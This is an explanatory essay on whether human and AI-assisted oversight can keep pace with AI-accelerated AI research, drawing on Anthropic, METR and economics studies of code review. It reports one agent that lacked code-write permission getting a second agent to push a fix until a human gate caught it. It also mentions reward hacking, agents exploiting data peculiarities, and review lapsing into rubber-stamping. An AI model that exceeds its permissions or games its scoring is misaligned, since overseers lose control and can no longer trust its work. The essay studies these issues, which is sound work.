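# Whether oversight capacity grows with the AI capabilities it is meant to pace

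## Why human review could limit the speed of AI development

Human review means having a person check an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. At the companies that build the most advanced AI models, AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments used to develop new models, and they do so faster than people can read the results. If a person has to check all of this work, the speed of human review limits how fast AI improves. AI systems can also help with the review, and a more capable model may check work better as well as produce it faster. Researchers and companies disagree about how much this helps, and therefore about whether the ability to oversee AI development grows along with AI capabilities.

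### How AI systems do AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of making AI models better or safer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. An idea might be that changing the training data in some way will make a model better at arithmetic. Someone then has to write the code, train one model with the change and one without, watch the machines for failures, and decide whether the difference in scores is real.

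AI systems already do a good deal of the work of AI development. According to *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

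In a more open-ended project, Claude agents worked on the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models.

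Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course. Another Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

All this seems to be making development faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports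 that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

The main reason to check each result is that later research builds on it. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method raises a model's score, but the gain comes from a bug that let the test questions into the training data. Until someone notices, every experiment that adopts the method starts from a false result. Reading the final write-up may not be enough to catch the error. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that do science, collects evaluations in which the failures behind polished papers showed up only in the code and logs.

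Agents also sometimes do things that nobody asked for. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, describes an agent that investigated faults in running software and had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it asked a second Claude agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. That case was fairly harmless, but a similar unrequested action in a project to train the next model could be much harder to undo.

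### The brake argument

The case for expecting human review to slow AI development runs as follows.

1. AI systems produce research and engineering work at a growing rate.
2. The hours that qualified people can give to reviewing it do not grow at anything like that rate, and those hours fix how much review gets done.
3. Nobody builds on work that no person has reviewed.
4. So, once output exceeds what people can review, the rate of human review sets the pace of AI development.

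If AI systems' work must be reviewed before others can build on it, the amount they can build on each week is either what the systems produce or what people can review, whichever is smaller. The amount people can review is the number of hours they spend reviewing multiplied by the amount of work they get through in an hour. While AI output is below that limit, better AI means faster progress. Once output exceeds the limit, producing more only lengthens the review queue.

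Until recently, software teams did not have to think about whether reviewers could keep up with new code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, attributes this to senior engineers being able to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Coding agents now write code faster than people can read it. Clinton reports the same problem at Anthropic, where it became obvious that the team "could only move as quickly as humans could review code".

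Anthropic connects the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI reduces the time for everything else to zero, the project finishes five times faster, and making AI faster still won't help. This calculation overstates the speedup because it assumes that the amount of material to review stays the same. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

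*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces anything that experts cannot understand.

AI assistance could mean that human hours no longer fix the amount of review. A model may raise *r* by sorting the queue or pointing a person to the suspicious lines; Osmani has coding agents triage incoming changes in this way. Or a model may do the review in the person's place. Wang explains that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses an automatic classifier to decide whether a change needs approval from two people, one or none, though some parts of the code always require a person. This kind of replacement makes human hours go further, but it also changes the rule that nobody builds on work until a person has reviewed it, because review by a model now counts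 as well.

Coupling means that oversight capacity depends on the same model capabilities that increase the need for oversight. Without it, each stronger model would create more work to check, and human review would limit development more. If the stronger model also improves checking, it can offset some of that added work, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel out.

The argument that human review limits speed also assumes that companies won't use unreviewed work. Nothing physically stops them, and a company that waits for its reviewers can lose ground to a competitor that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI's builders that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Companies do have selfish reasons to review, because bad code takes time to repair. The Claude Code team tracks reverted changes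 and incidents for this reason. According to Wang, if those rise, the team has only moved human time from reviewing to fixing. This incentive works for faults that surface quickly and hurt the company itself, but it is much weaker for a subtle flaw in a model's behaviour that shows up a year later or in somebody else's systems.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, argues that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds the reviewers' capacity. Reviewers still click "approve" but without really looking, so their review no longer slows development or protects anyone.

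It is uncertain how much human review slows AI development today. Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, but METR, by Lorica's account, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Both findings can hold if Anthropic can keep shifting review to machines, but whether it can is in dispute.

### The oversight gap

A shortage of reviewers could delay development, or development could continue with too little oversight. The framework in Chan and colleagues covers the second possibility.

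Under one two-part definition, an actor has oversight of the AI R&D process to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs it wants, for instance by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Either part can weaken while the other still looks sound. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody on it keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. The team still has plenty of control through tests, approvals and the ability to undo changes, but it is unclear how informed that control can remain.

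Four quantities follow from the definition:

- **Oversight capacity** is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes expertise as well as resources such as human labour and monitoring tools.
- **Oversight achieved** is the oversight that actually takes place. It can fall short of capacity, because an organisation may skip checks to save money or out of negligence.
- **Oversight demand** is how much oversight the work needs, given its volume, its difficulty, its error rate and the stakes.
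- **The oversight gap** is demand minus oversight achieved.

The gap is calculated from the oversight a company achieves, so even excellent monitoring tools don't narrow it if the company leaves them switched off. Chan and colleagues look at changes in the gap rather than define how much oversight is enough, because people weigh safety against cost and productivity differently. People can therefore use the framework to argue that a gap is widening without agreeing on how much oversight would close it.

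Automation could widen or narrow the gap between the demand for oversight and the capacity to provide it. Automating routine work frees researchers to do more oversight, but it also gives companies a reason to employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may spend the freed time making models more capable, which adds to the demand. AI systems leave behind logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, so their work is in some ways easier to audit than a person's. But the results may rest on unfamiliar mathematics or contain errors that people are bad at spotting. AI can speed up the creation of automated oversight tools, which may prove cheaper or more effective than human reviewers. It can also monitor other AI systems continuously, whereas monitoring human staff that way would be neither practical nor acceptable. However, researchers who no longer do the work by hand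 may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them recognise mistakes, and may stop supervising the agents they instruct.

On the demand side, more capable systems could make fewer errors than people, or they could make more because of limited ability, training data poisoned by an attacker, or reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. They also generate more experiments, code and decisions per week. If progress speeds up, each decision carries higher stakes, since the next model may be a bigger jump than the last. People deciding under time pressure also get careless. With very few humans left in the process, the power to develop and release dangerous capabilities could end up with a handful of people whom hardly anyone checks.

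These mechanisms are only possible ones, and counting them on each side does not show which side is stronger. To measure the gap directly, Chan and colleagues propose that companies sample AI-generated work, record how much review each item received, and track how many defects are found and when. If defects become more frequent while the level of review stays constant, demand for oversight has probably risen. However, this method misses undetected defects, and current detection methods may work better on human mistakes than on AI ones.

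According to the brake argument, when demand for review outgrows capacity and people still insist on review, work queues up and development slows. If they do not insist, development keeps its speed and the gap between demand and capacity widens.

### Throughput, assurance and pacing

Disputes about whether review "keeps up" often confuse throughput with assurance. Throughput is the amount of work reviewed per unit of time, regardless of how well it is reviewed. Assurance is justified confidence that the reviewed work is free of serious faults. The customers described in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* were already giving up assurance for throughput, with many changes getting "skims rather than deep reads".

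In a hypothetical example, agents produce 1,000 changes a week, and 5% of them contain a serious fault. A human team carefully reviews 200 of these changes, which contain 10 faults, and misses 20% of the faults, so 2 get through. With AI help, the team reviews all 1,000 changes and still misses 20% of the faults. Each accepted change is as trustworthy as before, but the team reviews five times as many changes, so 10 faults now get through each week. If the faster process misses 40% of the faults, 20 get through. To keep the weekly total at 2 while reviewing all 1,000 changes, the team would have to cut the share of faults it misses from 20% to 4%.

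Adding reviewing hours helps when there is too much work to review, but it helps less when the reviewer cannot follow the work at all. Scalable oversight addresses this second problem through methods for weaker overseers, human or AI, to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a less capable judge, in the hope that the judge can detect a false claim more easily when an opponent tries to expose it.

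Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of AI development, especially of AI research done by AI. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies called for the tools to do this. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, would pace only automated research that poses severe risks, and would redirect that research's staff and computing power to safety work and practical uses of AI. Unlike pacing, which requires a decision and a way to enforce it, a review bottleneck slows development without anyone choosing to slow it.

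There are three main positions on how AI assistance affects the human review bottleneck. The first is that human review will keep setting the pace, because people must still understand and answer for work that arrives faster than they can read it. The second is that assistance will let oversight keep up, because the capabilities that create the extra work can also be used to check it. The third is that assistance will speed up review without making it more reliable, so development will accelerate while serious faults get through at least as easily as before.

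## The view that human review will keep setting the pace

Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how AI speeds up the company's research, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that if people cannot read Claude's code as fast as Claude writes it, the speed of their review will limit how fast AI develops.

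The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark think this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. But reviewers have to read the code whatever its quality. The company has met similar limits outside engineering. Its employees now produce more ideas and tools than it can pursue. And after Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks, patching them became the slow part of cyber defence.

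People who hold this view can accept that AI makes reviewers faster. Their view requires only that people still do some of the review work as the total amount grows.

### Amdahl's law and the reviewers' hours

Suppose people do a share *h* of a job at their usual speed, and machines do the rest *s* times as fast as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole job then goes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*) times as fast. If people keep a tenth of the job, machines that are 10 times as fast make the whole job go about 5.3 times as fast. Machines that are 1,000 times as fast raise this to about 9.9, and it can't pass 10 however fast the machines get.

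A hypothetical company where 100 reviewers each spend 30 hours a week reviewing changes has 3,000 hours of human attention a week to spread over them.

| How the company reviews | Average human time per change | Changes cleared per week |
|---|---|---|
| A person spends 30 minutes on every change | 30 minutes | 6,000 |
| Assistants do 80% of the work on every change | 6 minutes | 30,000 |
| A person spends 30 minutes on 5% of changes and never sees the rest | 1.5 minutes | 120,000 |
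| A person spends 6 minutes on 5% of changes and never sees the rest | 18 seconds | 600,000 |

Assistance raises the limit by a factor of 20 in the third row and 100 in the fourth, but a limit remains unless the average human time per change falls to zero.

How much a higher limit helps depends on how fast the work grows. By Wang's figures, the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main codebase rose about twelvefold between May and September 2026. If the made-up company started at its limit and its work grew at that rate, a twentyfold increase in reviewing capacity would be used up in about five months. To keep up for another four months, the company would have to cut the average human time per change from 90 seconds to less than 8, and people would then be looking at almost none of the work.

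So the view holds only if there is something people can't hand over. Favaro and Clark suggest this is judgement, such as choosing what to work on, deciding whether to believe a result and knowing when to give up on an approach. They say people are better at this "for now", but suggest that research taste may be one more thing that AI systems fail at for a time and then learn. If so, the human share of any work that people no longer insist on seeing could fall to zero.

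### What happened at software firms

The best evidence that review limits output comes from ordinary software companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton studied what happens after a company adopts AI coding tools. They used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data covers code, task lists and calendars, which let them follow work from the first line written to the finished product.

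Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Companies adopted the tools at different times, so the economists could compare the change at a company that had just adopted them with the change over the same period at companies that had not yet done so. This isolates the effect of the tools only if both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the date of adoption depends heavily on how long legal approval, security checks and pilot projects take, which has little to do with how fast a company is growing. The assumption is plausible, though it would fail if companies rushed their approvals when they expected a busy year.

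The November 2026 version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) gives its main estimates for coding agents in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer or an agent submits for review.

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
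| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent reviewing | +43.4% |

Coding agents led to much more code but only a little more finished work. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviews took longer once they began, partly because reviewers sent more of the code back for revision. The agents therefore strained review both by producing more code and by producing code that needed more work.

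Counting finished tasks would understate companies' output if they had taken on bigger tasks. To check for this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning in the August version to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change.

But the estimate for finished work is not very stable. In August, with data up to March 2026, Chen and Stratton found no significant increase and could rule out one larger than 12%. The November estimate, with five more months of data, is above 12%. Perhaps the newer agents are better, or companies are learning to use them, or the estimate is sensitive to which firms and months are in the sample. Any of these would be a reason not to treat the size of the bottleneck as fixed.

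Woodruff also reports that 79.1% of the firms had already adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. Hiring relieves the bottleneck slowly, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it. The firms seem to have found the extra hours by moving existing engineers from writing code to reviewing it, which they can keep doing only while some engineers still write code.

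Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output in their model rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises 341.4%. Amdahl's law again explains the levelling off, since past some point faster coding adds nothing.

A gap between code written and products finished can have causes other than slow review. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, summarises a study of more than 100,000 developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which coding agents raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. The post treats this as confirmation that review is the binding constraint. But according to MIT Sloan's account of research by Demirer and co-authors, developers also have to test and polish a product and find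 out whether anybody wants it. The number of apps rose without a matching rise in downloads. Chen and Stratton's evidence is stronger on this point because they observed the review queue getting slower.

### Anthropic's faster progress

If human review was already limiting Anthropic's pace, giving Claude more of the work should have made little difference to overall speed. METR's November 2026 assessment of the company is the closest thing to a test of this.

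The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had about doubled, comparing its current pace with that from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

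When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks are also getting too easy for the newest models, which makes recent growth harder to measure.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI but called that estimate substantially uncertain, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. People were still doing essential work because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

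The public knows very little about the bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors), Mowshowitz (2026) reads the assessment much as Lorica does, as finding nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how much of a bottleneck human review was. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about it.

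A doubling of overall progress may sound modest enough to leave room for a serious human bottleneck. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that it implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. The argument of Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. AI is speeding up only the algorithms, so to double overall progress it has to make them improve about two to three times as fast.
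2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, a doubling of the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and a tripling takes nine times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. After several months of faster progress the remaining ones are harder, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the old amount.

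Cotra calls the figure very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

If researchers now work ten times as fast, then by Amdahl's law the part of their job that has not sped up previously took at most a tenth of their time. In that case, either checking never took much time, or AI has made it faster, or researchers now check less of what they use. METR's benchmark scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model gets the same score whether it improved with less checking or with better checking.

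The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic raises the same puzzle. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that faster coding could raise code output only so far if the rest of a researcher's job were a strict bottleneck. If that other work took half of the researcher's time at the start, output could at most double. A July note from METR (2026) describes two possible explanations for the eightfold increase. Coding may have become only moderately faster while extra code turned out to be very valuable, or coding may have become at least 23 times faster and researchers used the time saved to work on the other bottlenecks. Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept the model.

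The second of those explanations fits the view that human hours set the pace. Anthropic could have accelerated because its people stopped writing code and spent the time on work that only they could do, just as the firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved labour from coding to review. That shift would free up a lot of human attention, but it could happen only once. METR's findings are therefore good evidence against the claim that human review has already stopped Anthropic from speeding up, but much weaker evidence about whether it will do so later.

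### Could companies just stop requiring human review?

The main objection to this view is that a company can remove the limit by changing its own rules. In the made-up company, managers decide how many changes need human review. Favaro and Clark describe a possible future in which AI systems build their successors and people still work on oversight and verification, but the available computing power alone determines the pace of development.

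Many software companies already have AI review some of the code that AI writes. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so it stood to benefit from a finding that review capacity is a bottleneck.

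Sometimes the requirement for human review lapses without anyone deciding to drop it. Osmani cites vendor data in which changes merged with no review rose by 31.3%. Reviewers fell behind, and teams began merging code unread and got used to it, including teams with mature and disciplined engineering practices.

AI agents may not be the whole cause of looser review. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers across 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they also did among 228 developers in repositories where no agents were active.

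Chen and Stratton's results suggest otherwise, since reviewers at their firms took longer and commented more, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had written days earlier that most teams end up rubber-stamping AI code, withdrew the claim after reading the paper. But Woodruff notes that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports does not measure outages. The simulation may make such discipline harder to maintain, because an executive who compares 57.8% growth with 341.4% will want faster review. A company can cut its approval times either by helping people understand changes more quickly or by letting a model approve another model's work, and a chart of approval times would not show which it had done.

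The usual reply is that someone outside the company, or at least outside the team with the deadline, can make the decision. Some organisations already do this on a small scale. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for all AI-generated code after such code had caused outages. Ronacher describes an open-source project, Pi, that automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors, which keeps the volume manageable for its maintainers.

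A law could do the same for the companies that build advanced AI. If it required 30 minutes of human review for every change, the made-up company would be back to 6,000 changes a week however good its assistants were. Such a law would be hard to write, because a company could get around it by combining many small changes into a few very large ones. Pull requests are already getting bigger, according to Kerner. A limit on the size of a change would prevent that, but reviewers could still spend the 30 minutes approving changes without reading them.

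Enforcement would also need outsiders who can see what happens inside the company and who may interpret it differently. METR had access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

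Competition makes all of this harder, because a law that binds companies in one country may hand the lead to companies elsewhere. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, but it warns that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. Skipped reviews would be even easier to conceal, because they don't create unusual demand for chips or electricity. If governments enforced a requirement for human review, human reviewers' time would keep limiting AI development even after AI assistants could do the reviewing. The limit would then be a form of pacing, set by how much human review the law required.

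## The view that stronger models will supply the oversight they require

Osmani, who helped write the Claude Code team's account of how it reviews code, sums up the optimistic case by saying that the tools that produce the extra code are also the best means of keeping up with it. On this view, each stronger model adds reviewing capacity as well as work to review, so a company need not choose between waiting for its reviewers and skipping review. Few people who hold this view expect that to happen by itself, because someone has to use the models for oversight and check whether they do it well.

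### From recursive reward modelling to two feedback loops

The idea predates coding agents. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling. In ordinary reward modelling, people judge an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This fails once people can no longer judge the outputs. Leike and colleagues suggested training AI helpers to assist people with the judging. Someone who wants a system to write novels can't read thousands of drafts, but could have one helper summarise the plots and another check the grammar. People train each helper in the same way, on a task that is easier to judge than a whole novel. The finished system can later help people judge outputs on a harder task.

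Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, applied a similar idea to AI safety as a whole in a 2025 essay on what he calls "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, AI systems do AI research that produces more capable systems, which then do the research faster. In the safety loop, AI systems that are already safe enough to work with help people get better at handling more capable ones, which people can then use for the next round.

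The safety loop could include almost any work that helps people handle AI. Models already scan other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. They could also design tests for dangerous abilities, forecast risks, or help governments verify that a rival has kept an agreement to slow down. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks safety efforts are likely to fail if they stay tied to human labour, because AI-accelerated capabilities research would outpace them. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast while safety research still depended on people, safety researchers who expected ten years to prepare for some future system would get one. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for disaster unless safety needs only a little work, or companies and governments hold capabilities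 back for a long time. He would not rely on either.

Carlsmith starts from the same difference in speed as people who expect human review to set the pace. They expect the slow part of the process to hold back the fast part, but he fears that capabilities research will leave safety research behind, since nothing forces it to wait.

His main target is alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He wants AI systems that can safely do all the thinking this research involves, at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building them should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence directly, and that they could then help with the rest. People could still evaluate the research as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. But the AI systems would continue without waiting for human review, so the brake argument's premise that nobody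 builds on unreviewed work would be false.

Carlsmith also sees a commercial reason for hope. If people can't tell good AI research from bad, that slows the automation of capabilities research and most other sciences as well, so companies have a strong reason to get better at checking. But he cautions that alignment research may be harder to check than those fields, and that the solutions may come too late.

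### How the Claude Code team reviews code

The review process at Claude Code is probably the most detailed public example of a company using its models to check its models' work. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. According to Wang, a typical change goes through these stages:

1. Before submission, Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh context, without the first agent's history.
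2. After submission, a standard set of automated tests runs on several platforms. A failure blocks the change.
3. Several Claude agents hunt for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on whether each reported bug is real, and the process ranks the survivors by severity. A separate review looks for security flaws. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two.
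5. The change joins a queue, where the tests run again on the latest version of the code.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and other users get it in stages. The author and an engineer on call watch for trouble. They can switch the new feature off or revert the change.

The team wants most changes to go through with at most one person involved, who may be the author. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a programmer's commentary on the process, paddo (2026) adds that changes to billing, the automatic updater and the files that control testing still go to a person, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Anthropic offers customers a similar arrangement (*Claude Approvals*), in which a policy file sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a codebase and where Claude may approve.

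A second layer of review could in principle catch most of the faults that the first one misses. Suppose a team's first check misses 20% of serious faults and a second check also misses 20%. If the two miss faults independently, only 4% get past both. The hypothetical team with 1,000 changes a week needed that miss rate to review five times as much without letting more faults through. Agents can read everything twice, which was rarely practical for people. But the assumption of independence may not hold in the Claude Code process, where, as paddo points out, every AI reviewer is Claude.

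The team also has a method for using better models to improve review. It turns every past incident into a test case, and it accepts a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or underlying model only if the reviewer's score on those cases goes up. The team therefore doesn't adopt a stronger model as the reviewer just because it writes better code.

The reviewers have needed some managing. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. InfoQ reports that a reviewer was also spending most of its effort on code that predated the change, and that the team says it still lacks one control.

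The last stage differs from the others because it reduces the damage faults cause without finding more of them before release. If engineers can undo a bad change in minutes, they can tolerate missing a larger share of faults, so they need less oversight. This suits a coding tool, but it would help little with a fault whose damage nobody can undo, such as a leak of private data.

### What the figures say about AI review

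Changes to Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000, though the second number may reflect an unusually busy day. The Claude Code team works in a separate codebase with its own figures. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May figure. Anthropic (2026) now describes the bottleneck as the infrastructure for storing, building and testing code. Review evidently did not stop the growth, but the volume of changes alone doesn't show how good the review was.

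Wang reports that merged changes to Claude Code's own codebase more than doubled between June and September, while the share that engineers had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20%, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. So the average change became more reliable, but the team may still have had slightly more bad changes to undo.

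People revert a change only after they notice something wrong with it, so reverts are decent evidence about crashes and broken features but miss flaws with no visible symptoms. Engineers can also deal with a fault by releasing another fix or switching the feature off, which may not be recorded as a revert. And agents may now submit many small, safe changes that people would not have bothered to make, which would lower the share of changes reverted even if the risky ones were as bad as before.

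The figures also do not isolate the effect of review. According to Willison's markers, Anthropic released several new models between June and September, including Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, so Claude may simply have written better code. That would still support the view that oversight can keep up, because better code needs less checking, but it would not show that Claude had become a better reviewer.

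A retrospective test gives more direct evidence. Anthropic examined past incidents on its chat service, claude.ai, and estimated that if Claude had reviewed every change to the codebase, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs responsible from reaching users. Engineers and existing checks had already missed all of these bugs, so the test measures what Claude would add to the existing process. It doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people catch Claude would miss.

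Catching a third of the faults that would otherwise escape is an improvement, but a small one compared with the growth in the number of changes. If other things stay the same, two thirds of those faults still get through, so the total returns to its old level once the number of changes has risen by half. Anthropic's main codebase passed that point long ago. A newer Claude might catch more than a third, but Anthropic credits its engineers with the code behind that figure, and bugs in Claude's code may be easier or harder for Claude to detect.

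When Anthropic launched its review product, it also reported that the share of its pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using the product internally. Far more changes clearly now get a proper reading, whether from a person or a model, but the figures don't show how many of the comments prevented a serious fault.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Besides checking software, the models in Carlsmith's safety loop have to improve the methods people use to supervise and train later models. Two studies in 2026 tried this.

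Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the April experiment in which Claude agents scored 97% on a supervision problem and two human researchers scored 23%. The problem was a small-scale version of people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves, in which a weak model stood in for the people and taught a stronger one. A method's score is the share it recovers of the gap between the teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance.

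The two people spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier research. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing findings on a forum and submitting ideas to a server that scored them. Together the copies worked 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week, at a cost of only about $22 an hour. Each copy began with a different, deliberately vague hint. Without the hints, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

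The agents found the winning method using a dataset of chat tasks. It recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems that the agents had not worked on and 47% on coding problems, which was still about double the human result. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. This test covered only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so the failure isn't conclusive. But Anthropic also thinks the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

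In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a broader test, covering ten known kinds of misbehaviour such as deception, power seeking and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each kind, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents looked for a way to train it out of a small model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. A method that failed to improve even one of the benchmarks scored zero overall. The agents could repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

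These methods generalised better. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single one, the improvement did not generalise. After the April study, Anthropic had similarly recommended letting agents test their ideas on more than one dataset.

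For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, up to eight hours each to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction. This is mild evidence against the suggestion that people must keep supplying research taste, at least on problems with a clear score.

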